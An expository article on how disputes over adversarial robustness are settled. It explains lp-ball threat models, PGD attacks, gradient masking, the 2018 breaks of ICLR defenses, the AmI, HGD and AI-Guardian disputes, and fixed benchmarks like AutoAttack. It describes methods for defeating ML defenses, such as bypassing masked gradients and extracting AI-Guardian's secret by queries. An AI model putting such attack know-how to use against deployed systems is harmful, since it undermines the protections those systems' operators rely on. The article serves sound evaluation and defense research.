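# Fixed benchmarks and threat models stated in advance as ways to settle disputes over adversarial robustness

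## Why a successful attack on a defense can still be disputed

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately designs inputs to make it fail. In 2013 two research groups showed that an attacker could make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have since proposed many defenses (training methods, model designs or added components meant to make a model resist such inputs), but other researchers have broken most of them, often quickly.

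Researchers whose defense has been broken may answer that the attack was unfair, out of scope or badly run, and sometimes they are right. From about 2018 the field adopted three conventions to limit these disputes. Defenders state a threat model in advance, specifying the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities under which they claim the defense holds. Evaluators run the same fixed attacks on every model, most often a package called AutoAttack, and post the scores on a public leaderboard. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, but the problem has reached language models. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that language model defenses are usually tested only against fixed attack strings or weak optimization methods.

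### The set of allowed changes

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of evaluation guidelines by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), gives a similarly broad definition. Most experiments use a narrower one, in which an adversarial example is a slightly changed copy of an image that the model labels wrongly. In a talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called the broad definition correct but hard to formalize, and the narrow one incomplete but easy to formalize.

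"Small" needs a measure. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 little photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is a list of 3,072 numbers. An lp norm turns a list of changes d1, d2, …, dn into a single size:

(|d1|^p + |d2|^p + … + |dn|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, the largest change outweighs the others, and the l-infinity norm is the size of that largest change. The lp-ball around an image is the set of all inputs within a distance epsilon of it, so in the l-infinity ball no pixel value changes by more than epsilon.

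A common choice on CIFAR-10 is epsilon = 8/255, or about 0.031. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps. A pixel with a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, which few people would notice. A red value of 3 can only move between 0 and 11, because values can't go below 0. All 3,072 values in an image may change independently, with up to 17 settings each, so the ball can hold up to 17^3072 different images, a number with 3,780 digits.

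Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. If even one allowed change causes a misclassification, the input counts as a failure. How hard such a change is to find depends partly on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's design and parameters and can compute with them directly. Under black-box access, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and must use other methods, such as submitting images and reading the model's answers.

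### Searching the ball

The usual white-box search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is close to the best an attacker can do with gradients alone. PGD needs a loss function L, a number that is large when the model gets the image wrong. The gradient of L lists, for each of the 3,072 values, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Developers normally use gradients to adjust a model's parameters so that the loss falls. PGD leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image so that the loss rises. In the l-infinity ball each step is

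x(t+1) = Proj( x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(x(t), y) ) )

where x(t) is the image after t steps, y is its correct label, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so a pixel value moves up or down by exactly α (or stays put if its gradient is zero). Proj moves any value that has left the ball back to the ball's edge. Take the red value of 120 again, with epsilon at 8 and α at 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack starts from a random point in the ball, say 123. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. For other norms, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the general form, in which the steepest direction under the chosen norm replaces the sign. An older and weaker attack, the fast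 gradient sign method, takes a single step of size epsilon and stops.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack on an image shows that a misclassified copy exists within the allowed distance of the original. If the attack fails, such a copy may still exist, and a better search might find it. Accuracy measured under any attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

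Mądry and colleagues reported the accuracy of a single CIFAR-10 model under several attacks, all with epsilon set to 8. The model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. The same model scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. It scored 46.8% under an attack with a different loss function. That attack may have failed on different images than PGD did, so the two together may have fooled more images than either alone.

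Computing the exact value would make attacks unnecessary, but it is rarely practical. The ball contains 17^3072 images, too many to try one by one, and cleverer methods have a different problem. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but n units allow up to 2^n patterns. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no one knows a method that is always fast. Its algorithm puts off splitting into on and off cases for as long as it can, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that it worked on a family of 45 small networks with 300 ReLU units each. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification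 is already coNP-hard, a comparable level of difficulty, for networks with two layers. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition.

Other proof methods give only a lower bound on the exact value, which is the share of test images proven to have no adversarial example in the ball. Carlini and colleagues judged in 2019 that such methods often required networks designed with the proof in mind, and that the estimated robustness of the best unproven defenses was frequently orders of magnitude better. Most published figures are therefore upper bounds from attacks, and their usefulness depends on how good the attack was.

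A defense can make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three ways a defense can cause it. If a component has sudden jumps, its gradients are missing or wrong, but the attacker can compute gradients through a smooth approximation instead. If the defense makes random choices at test time, the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next, but the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. If the defense feeds an image through a long loop of computation, the gradient can become extremely small or large, but the attacker can rewrite the problem to remove the loop.

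Thermometer encoding shows how large the resulting error can be. This defense replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Most tiny changes to a pixel leave the row the same and the rest flip a digit, so there is no usable gradient. The original paper introduced an attack designed for this format, and the defended model still scored 50% against it at epsilon = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a ramp when computing gradients and brought the score to 0%. A stronger version, which was also trained on adversarial examples, fell from 80% to 30%. The original paper's results already included a warning sign. The white-box attack had left the stronger version at 80%, but adversarial examples made on a different model, without any access to the defended one, cut its accuracy to 67%, even though an attacker with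 more knowledge should do at least as well.

### Five replies to a working attack

Attackers have the easier burden of proof, because they need one method that works, while the defender has to show that no method can. Even so, an adversarial example refutes a defense only if it contradicts what the defense claimed. Mądry and colleagues give the extreme case. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell what was in it. Success with changes that large doesn't show whether the defense works. To break a defense, an attack must stay within the stated threat model and push robust accuracy well below the claimed figure.

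Suppose a research group publishes a filter that cleans images before a classifier receives them. The group writes that the filtered classifier "withstands adversarial attacks" with 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but gives no epsilon, does not describe the attacker, and releases no code. An outsider rebuilds the filter from the paper, runs a white-box attack with epsilon = 8/255 and a loss function written for this filter, and reduces the accuracy to 4%. The group can answer in five ways. The filter is invented, but the replies below have counterparts in the literature.

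1. The change was too large. The group says it had 4/255 in mind, and nothing in its paper contradicts that. The real case is Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), a detector of adversarial examples for face recognition. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found no threat model in the paper. The authors told him privately that they had meant a bound of 0.01, about a third of the usual figure.

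2. The attacker knew too much. The group says that a real attacker would not have the filter's parameters, or would not know that there was a filter. After Athalye and colleagues broke a defense that rebuilds images from random patches, its authors suggested that it might be stronger against someone without complete information about the patching process.

3. Nobody claimed to stop this kind of attack. The group says the filter was for a few badly corrupted pixels, and the outsider changed all of them slightly. In its purest form the reply is that there was no defense at all. The authors of a detection method called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as one, though their paper included an attempt to evade it and reported that the attempt failed.

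4. The outsider tested something else. Without code, the rebuilt filter may differ from the original in ways that matter. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had to re-implement seven of the ten detectors they studied, because the authors had released no code even on request. Even careful attackers make substitutions: Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense PixelDefend with a newer version of its image model, because a trained copy was available.

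5. The attack was specially tuned. The group says that no rival filter has had to face an expert working on it alone, so the 4% is not comparable with anyone else's score. Tuning does matter. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied runs the network many times with random units switched off and flags images on which the answers vary. Their first attack written for it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the adversarial examples. They worked out why, changed the loss function and succeeded 98% of the time.

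Any of these five replies could be true of the filter, but because the claim is vague, the group can move from one to the next. If the outsider repeats the attack at 4/255, the group can object to what the attacker knew, and after a black-box attack it can question the rebuilt code. Stating the size bound, the attacker's knowledge and the type of attack would rule out most replies on those points. Publishing the code would settle most complaints about re-implementation. The complaint about tuning would remain, because it concerns the comparison between defenses and would hold even if the 4% were exactly right.

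AmI shows how long such a dispute can last. Carlini made images that fooled the original network with high confidence, without taking the detector into account, and repeated this until the detector missed one. The attack always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 tries. Four years later, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) reopened the matter in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They reproduced the 0% detection rate at the default value, 60, of a setting that controls how strongly AmI amplifies certain neurons. With the setting at 5, AmI caught the same images. This supports the reply that the attack was tested with the wrong settings, but it is weaker support than it seems. The images came from a search against the detector at 60, and an attacker facing a detector at 5 would search again. Ma and colleagues also give no false alarm rate at the new value. To match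 the detection rates in the original paper, they needed a different value for nearly every type of attack, and a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose the value to match. The original paper never defined the setting, so there was no fixed defense to evaluate. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) still describes AmI's method as background.

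Authors can also change the defense after the attack. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) describes reducing a defense accepted at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, to 0% accuracy by modifying one line of its evaluation code. The defense's authors responded with a new component.

### The breaks of 2018

These arguments became urgent because so many defenses were broken at once. According to the talk by Athalye and colleagues, ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted thirteen papers on defenses for its 2018 meeting. Nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and they broke six completely and one partly. Athalye put the attacks online three days after the papers were accepted, according to a March 2018 Wired article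 by Tom Simonite.

| Defense | Test images | Allowed change | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (l2, normalized) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 0% |
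| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (l2, normalized) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (l-infinity) | 15% |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The figures for thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend are for each defense alone, without the adversarial training also proposed for it.

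Several of the defenders had considered a stronger attack and ruled it out. The defenders who proposed random resizing and padding had reduced their own model's accuracy to 32.8% and called an attack over many more random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% by averaging gradients over samples of those choices. PixelDefend reported 46% accuracy and considered an attack through the whole system impractical, because the gradients vanished and the computation was heavy. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the difficult component reduced accuracy to 9%. Both published figures reflected only the attacks that the defenders had tried.

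Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with the nearest image that a generative model can produce. They showed that adversarial examples exist among the generator's images, so the defense would fail completely if the replacement step worked perfectly. In practice the step is imprecise, and its errors made that attack fail. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time.

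The two defenses that withstood the 2018 attacks both train the model on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues had reported about 46% accuracy under attack for their method, adversarial training, and had publicly invited attacks on their models. Cascade adversarial training had claimed only 16%. Carlini counts both as "correct" defenses in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*. Strictly, their figures are upper bounds like any others, and the 2018 attacks showed only that three skilled people could not lower them much.

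Athalye and colleagues kept to the threat model stated in each paper, which prevented most complaints about the size of the change or the attacker's knowledge. Simonite still described some academic argument over details, but little dispute about the main message. The work was also slow. Carlini and colleagues later disclosed that the attackers spent five times as long re-implementing the defenses as testing them.

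### An attacker who does not know about the defense

The hardest of these arguments to settle was about what the attacker knows, and it drew partly on distinctions that the researchers attacking the defenses had made themselves. The ten detectors in the 2017 study were add-ons that try to flag adversarial examples so the system can reject them. Carlini and Wagner tested them against three kinds of attacker. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its parameters. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector.

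All ten detectors failed against the perfect-knowledge attacker, though some forced the attacker to make larger changes. The zero-knowledge attacker was the minimum test. Carlini and Wagner reasoned that any detector should pass it easily, and that one that failed it would fail the harder tests too. Six of the ten did much worse than their authors had believed. One had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

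Passing the test, however, was very weak evidence of robustness. Another detector caught 98.5% of the zero-knowledge attacker's images of handwritten digits. It failed every time against the perfect-knowledge attacker, who had to change the images only about 10% more on average than to fool a model without the detector.

Some defenders nevertheless took resisting a zero-knowledge attacker as their standard. One argument for this standard appears in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), which describes a user who downloads a public model and quietly adds a filter. An attacker can study the public model in full without knowing that the filter exists. On this view, an attacker who knows everything is an "extreme" case.

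One well-documented dispute involved the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), a neural network that cleans images before classification. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) reported first place in a NIPS competition on defenses, and their abstract said that HGD made models more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks. The body of the paper described the white-box attacks as "oblivious attacks according to Carlini and Wagner's definition". In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used ordinary PGD to attack the denoiser and classifier together, and reduced accuracy to 0% with epsilon at 4/255, a tighter limit than the original paper had used.

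Whether the attack broke the defense depends on which claim in the HGD paper is being tested. The attack refutes the abstract as most readers would understand "white-box", but the body of the paper makes a narrower claim, which assumes an attacker who knows less than this one did. Athalye and Carlini argued that the narrower claim was not worth making, since any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place, and many earlier defenses already resisted attackers who did not. That seems right for a published defense and less obviously so for the user with a private filter, although keeping a filter secret is a different kind of protection from having one that withstands attackers who know about it.

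In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that Carlini and Wagner regretted not making the purpose of the zero-knowledge test explicit, and asked researchers to stop citing the 2017 study to justify that test. The request had limited effect. Later that year *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, listed the three attackers as settings that detectors should handle. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) cites Carlini's work for an attacker unaware of the defense, although it adds one with perfect knowledge. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes HGD as improving robustness against white-box attacks, although plain PGD had reduced that robustness to zero seven years earlier.

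## The view that the claim must be stated before the attack

The group with the invented filter could move from one reply to the next because it had never said what the filter should withstand. Carlini and colleagues regard this as a failure of science as well as of security. They write in their 2019 guidelines that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, which means that some experiment could contradict it. Suppose researchers claim only that their model is "robust". If they mean robust against everything, anyone can refute the claim by painting over the picture. If they mean robust against an unspecified set of attacks, they can always place a successful attack outside the set, so the claim can't be refuted. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the threat model as part of the defense.

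The argument holds even for researchers who have no particular attacker in mind. Some want to know how a system behaves in its worst case, which random testing is unlikely to reveal. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. A deliberate search does better, but the worst case is undefined until someone specifies which inputs count. The nine people who signed the guidelines included researchers who work on attacks, such as Carlini and Athalye, and researchers who work on defenses, such as Mądry.

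### The attacker's goal and capabilities

The attacker's goal determines which errors count. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Untargeted attacks are easier, at least in theory, so a defender who claims to stop them is making a stronger claim. Athalye and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet because an attacker achieves little by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman. In malware detection, only one kind of error may matter, since attackers want malicious programs to pass as harmless and rarely want the reverse. Once the goal is stated, defenders can no longer reply that they never meant to prevent that kind of error.

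A threat model must also limit the attacker's capabilities. An attacker without limits could alter the model's stored parameters or replace the image with a different one, and nobody designs an image classifier to withstand that. Defenders usually choose a distance measure D and a budget ε, and count an altered version x′ of an image x only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Some tasks need a different kind of limit. In malware detection, for example, the attacker may rewrite any amount of the program as long as it still does its damage.

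With D and epsilon fixed, robustness becomes a number that someone could in principle compute. Carlini and colleagues give two versions. One is the worst-case loss within the budget:

average over (x, y) of [ max of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here f is the model, x an image, y its correct label and L the loss. For each image, one takes the most damaging allowed change, records the loss, and then averages over the images. If L is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of images that some allowed change can spoil, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. The other version has no budget. It is the average size of the smallest change that works:

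average over (x, y) of [ min of D(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y ]

The average smallest successful change and robust accuracy at a fixed budget can rank defenses differently. For example, the smallest successful changes against model A on four images might be 2, 6, 10 and 14 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, an average of 8. A model B that fails at exactly 8 steps on every image has the same average. With a budget of 7, A has a robust accuracy of 50% and B has 100%. With a budget of 9, A still has 50% and B has 0%. A group that has committed to one measure and one budget cannot switch to a more flattering pair after an attack. Stating the budget also rules out the reply that the change was too large, and stating the type of change rules out the reply that the defense was only for a few corrupted pixels.

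These limits apply to the altered image and must not restrict how the attacker finds it. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, an earlier version of the same advice, Carlini (2018) argued that no reasonable threat model allows an attacker 100 steps of gradient descent but forbids 1,000. Some evaluations have needed a million steps. For the same reason, a defender cannot exclude an attack just because someone designed it for that defense. If the claim covers every change in the ball, one successful change counts against the claim, however the attacker found it. This answers the complaint about tuning for tests of the claim itself, but not for comparisons between two defenses.

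Stating a threat model doesn't resolve a defender's complaint that an outsider tested a different system. To address that complaint, Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to release their code and trained models, ideally with a single command that runs the whole defense on one input. Conference papers often have only eight pages, too few to describe every detail, so the code can serve as the definitive description.

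### Which secrets a defender may keep

Defenders have often tried to limit what the attacker is assumed to know, and the guidelines respond with a rule from cryptography. Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. In machine learning, this means a threat model should assume that the attacker knows the defense algorithm, though it may assume the parameters are secret. Defenders then can't dismiss an attack by saying that a real attacker would not have known there was a filter.

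The principle allows a defense to keep a key secret, but Carlini and colleagues set two conditions. The defender must have an efficient way to replace the key if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about it. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for each input meet both conditions, as long as the attacker knows their distribution, because learning one set does not help with the next. A fixed list of random numbers that the defense adds to the network's output fails, because an attacker can work out what the output would have been without them and subtract it from what the system returned to recover the list.

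AI-Guardian, a defense that appeared at IEEE S&P in 2023, depended on secrecy that failed in practice. Its designers published an ordinary classifier and kept a protected way of using it on a server. The server pasted a secret pattern over secret pixel positions in each image. The classifier had learned in training to respond to this pattern with labels shuffled in a secret order, and the server reversed the shuffle. The designers argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to obtain the pattern.

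Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, needed only to send images to the server. He started with a blank image and changed one pixel at a time. If the output stayed the same, that pixel lay under the pattern. For the 28-by-28 images of MNIST, this takes 785 queries. He recovered the shuffled order without any queries, by checking on the public classifier which wrong label was easiest to reach from each class. To find the pattern, he adjusted a guess until its outputs matched the server's, reusing answers he already had. He tested each step on 100 newly trained models, and the recovery was perfect every time.

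Once the secret was known, robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%. The designers' threat model allowed queries to the protected system, and the attack stayed within their limit of 0.25 per pixel value, so they had little basis for objecting, and they acknowledged the break. The secret would probably have failed the other test as well, because the classifier had to learn the pattern and the shuffled order in training and would have needed retraining if they were replaced after a leak.

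### The same rule for attackers

A stated threat model also limits what an attacker may call a break. Carlini and colleagues write that if a paper claims robustness to l2 changes of size up to 1.5, an attack paper has to stay within that limit. Finding adversarial examples with an l-infinity size below 0.1 would be useful research, because it would show that the defense may have limited value in practice. But it would not be a break, since the defenders never claimed to resist such changes.

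The two limits overlap, so whether an example counts against the claim depends on whether the altered image lies in the set that the defenders named, not just on which norm the attacker used. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the attacker changes every pixel by 0.1, the l2 size is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, which is well outside the claim. If the attacker changes no more than 225 pixels, each by at most 0.1, the l2 size is at most 0.1 × √225 = 1.5, and the example counts against the claim.

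Attackers gain from staying within the stated threat model. Athalye and colleagues noted that it is often easy to find nearly invisible adversarial examples by ignoring the threat model. Because they stayed within it, they could conclude that the original evaluations were inadequate and the claims wrong. The same rule required them to acknowledge that their attacks on adversarial training, though they fooled the model on many images, did not invalidate its claim. They also cited work by Sharma and Chen from 2017 as evidence that training only on l-infinity examples gives limited robustness to other kinds of change. That is a weakness of the method, but it does not contradict anything Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

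Benchmark designers can make the same mistake as attackers. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fault DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, partly for testing models under threat models other than those used in their training.

### Earlier descriptions of the attacker

Researchers working on spam filters and intrusion detectors had described attackers systematically for more than a decade before the guidelines appeared. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks by three properties. Influence is whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only probes the finished system. Specificity is whether the attacker cares about one particular input or any input that works. The security violation is either a loss of integrity, where harmful items get through, or a loss of availability, where errors are so frequent that the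 system is unusable.

This scheme sorts attacks but doesn't produce a testable claim, because none of the three properties limits the size of the change. Two of its assumptions have lasted, though. Barreno and colleagues considered it standard security practice to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They also warned that measuring an algorithm against one type of attack would lead to an arms race, as attackers devised types that the evaluation had left out.

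In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues described the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, the division that the guidelines later used. They defined the attack as minimizing the classifier's "malicious" score g(x) while keeping the distance d(x, x0) from the original sample x0 at or below a maximum, d_max. They then measured how the classifier's performance changed as they raised d_max. In one test, on malicious PDF files, the attacker could add content but could not feasibly remove any, a limit that no lp-ball expresses.

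Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, split the attacker's knowledge into four items: the training data, the features the system uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. This is more exact than the usual labels, which researchers use inconsistently. Biggio and Roli call an attacker "zero-knowledge" if it has no exact knowledge of any of the four items but can query the system, while Carlini and Wagner used the term for an attacker who does not know that a detector exists. "Targeted" is ambiguous too. In most work on images, a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, but in the older taxonomies it aims at a particular input or victim. Readers of a paper that claims robustness to "zero-knowledge targeted attacks" therefore can't be sure which attackers the claim covers.

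### A public list of claims

The RobustML website was an attempt to collect precise claims in one place. It lists white-box defenses with public code. Each entry gives the data set, the norm and epsilon, the accuracy on unaltered images and the accuracy claimed under attack, with a column for outside analyses. For example, one entry claims 99% accuracy on unaltered MNIST images and 80% under attack, for the l2 norm with an epsilon of 1.5. Defenders can use the accompanying software package, also called RobustML, to write the threat model into the model's code, so that an outsider can test an attack against exactly that claim.

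A list like this makes some rulings easy to check. RobustML lists an l2 limit of 0.05 for a defense called Pixel Deflection. Athalye and Carlini attacked it with l-infinity changes of at most 4/255, or about 0.016, and reduced its accuracy to 0%. Papers on ImageNet often report the l2 size of a change as a root-mean-square average over the pixels. If the 0.05 is such an average, the attack was well within the limit, because the average cannot exceed the largest change.

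RobustML lists HGD, the denoiser from the 2018 dispute, among white-box defenses with a claim of 75% at 4/255, although the body of the HGD paper assumed an attacker who did not know about the denoiser. Such an entry commits the defenders only if they wrote or accepted it.

A clear claim makes an outside test easier to judge, but RobustML received too few claims and too few checks. In 2018 Carlini counted more than 200 papers on defenses. RobustML's main list has 14 defenses, the newest from a 2019 conference, and its separate list of unpublished defenses has four. Croce and colleagues, who were introducing their own leaderboard, plausibly attributed the site's decline to its running no attacks itself and relying entirely on community evaluations, which were too infrequent. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that for every ten papers proposing defenses, only one re-evaluated existing ones.

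### Turning a slogan into a claim

Suppose that the makers of the invented filter had first described it only as "robust to small perturbations". In their 2018 talk, Athalye and colleagues listed what a reader would still need to know: the data set, the definition of an adversarial example, and what the attacker knows about the architecture, the parameters, the training data and any randomness. For a black-box claim, the reader also needs to know whether the attacker may send queries. Their sample claim was short. It promised 90% accuracy on ImageNet for l2 distortion below 5, against an attacker with white-box knowledge. The makers of the filter could write something similar:

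> The filtered classifier correctly labels at least 60% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under every change that moves no colour value by more than 8/255. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, who knows the code and parameters of both the filter and the classifier and may use any method and any amount of computation. The code and the trained model are public.

An outsider now writes a loss function specifically for the filter, runs 5,000 steps of PGD with a limit of 6/255, and reduces accuracy to 22%. This breaks the claim, because any change within 6/255 is also within 8/255, and the claim allows an attacker to know everything about the filter and use any method.

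Another outsider rotates each image by up to 30 degrees, and accuracy falls to 15%. People can still recognise the pictures easily, so the result should worry anyone who plans to use the filter. But rotation moves edges across the image and changes many colour values by far more than 8/255, so the result doesn't refute the claim. The makers would have a weaker case if they had advertised a general defense. Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who claims a general defense to test it against rotations, common image corruptions and random noise as well.

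The third attack is harder to judge. A team runs two attacks at 8/255, one of which leaves 63% accuracy and the other 64%. Both figures are above the claimed 60%, but the attacks fool the classifier on different images, and it gets only 57% of the images right under both. The claim covers every allowed change, so an image counts as lost if either attack succeeds on it. The claim of 60% is therefore false, but a gap of three points is hardly a break, so the sensible outcome is a correction. Carlini and colleagues write that if a defense claims 99% accuracy and later work reduces it to 80%, papers should report 80% from then on. By the same rule, papers should now report 57% for this classifier.

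### Narrow claims, late claims and the checklist

A defender can protect a claim from refutation by making it very narrow. For example, ordinary image files store colour values in steps of 1/255. If the attacker has to submit such a file, a claim of robustness to changes of up to 0.5/255 covers no possible change, so every classifier meets it. Real cases, such as the narrower claim in the HGD paper, are less blatant.

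The demand for falsifiability does not exclude such claims, because an experiment could contradict them, so Carlini and colleagues add further requirements. A defense offered for security should assume an attacker who might realistically exist, and its designers should justify the limit on perturbation size. These requirements involve judgements about what is worth defending, which researchers can dispute just as they dispute attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, call for benchmark threat models that apply better to real-world use, but accept that "lab" threat models have a separate value. Carlini and colleagues also concede in their guidelines that lp-balls match real threats poorly, a criticism that others have taken much further.

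Peer review may push defenders to make overly broad claims. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?*, Carlini complained that reviewers seemed to want to reject any paper that didn't claim to work under every threat model, and that nearly any paper claiming strong results on all of them was wrong. He preferred modest claims with good evaluations. This is one researcher's impression of peer review, but it suggests a benefit that the objection overlooks. Stating a threat model lets researchers publish a limited result honestly, and readers who see the limits can decide what the result is worth.

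Another objection is that nobody registers the claim beforehand. "In advance" only means before outsiders attack, and by then the defenders have run their own experiments. They can try several norms and budgets and publish the ones at which their model looks best. They can also contradict themselves between the abstract and the body of the paper, as happened with HGD. RobustML came closest to a formal register, but it did not require anyone to file a claim before running experiments. None of this affects whether a single claim is true, but it does distort comparisons, because each group may have picked the conditions that suit its own model.

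Carlini and colleagues describe the items on the guidelines' checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They think that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest defenses, including adversarial training, do not. The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. These limits are not a serious problem for the view that the claim must come first, because the threat model already determines what would count against the claim. The checklist helps defenders find such evidence before someone else does, but it can't guarantee that they will.

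Several items are simple checks on whether an attack is working. Once an attack has run long enough, doubling the number of steps should make no difference, while a larger distortion budget should always make it more successful. With enough distortion, accuracy must fall to the level of guessing. Some robustness claims can be ruled out without running an attack. On MNIST, the median l2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no defense can truthfully claim that the median distortion needed to fool it is higher than that.

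AI-Guardian failed a check of this kind. Its designers reported that an attacker who replaced the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time. Carlini pointed out that the model would have to recognise images while ignoring nearly everything in them. He used the 2019 checklist to explain why he had considered the defense "obviously insecure" before attacking it. AI-Guardian's stated threat model made the break hard to dispute, but reviewers at a leading conference had still accepted its claim of 98% robustness four years after the checklist came out.

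## The view that every defense should face the same fixed attacks

The 2019 checklist asks defenders to run strong attacks and check that the attacks have converged, but defenders still have to choose the settings. Croce and Hein (2020) argued in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that many evaluations go wrong at this step. They wrote that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could misjudge their own defenses. They attributed this to the lack of a test that worked reliably without tuning for each new defense.

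PGD alone needs a step size, a number of steps, a number of restarts and a loss function. A defender may unintentionally get an inflated score by choosing these badly, and if an outsider chooses them well, the defender can reply that the attack was specially tuned. Using the same fixed settings for every defense avoids both problems. The makers of the invented filter last replied that no rival had faced an expert working on it alone, but here the same program would score their filter and its rivals.

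Croce and Hein's program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks: two versions of an improved PGD, a search for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it, and a random search that needs no gradients. For defenses that make no random choices, the settings stay the same across data sets, models and norms. Users supply the model and the images, along with the norm and epsilon, which a threat model stated in advance already specifies.

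### A step size that adjusts itself

Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, and the best value differs from model to model. Croce and Hein also found that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so an attack with many steps isn't necessarily strong. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps large enough to cross the whole ball of allowed perturbations and shortens them when progress stalls. Its only remaining setting is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

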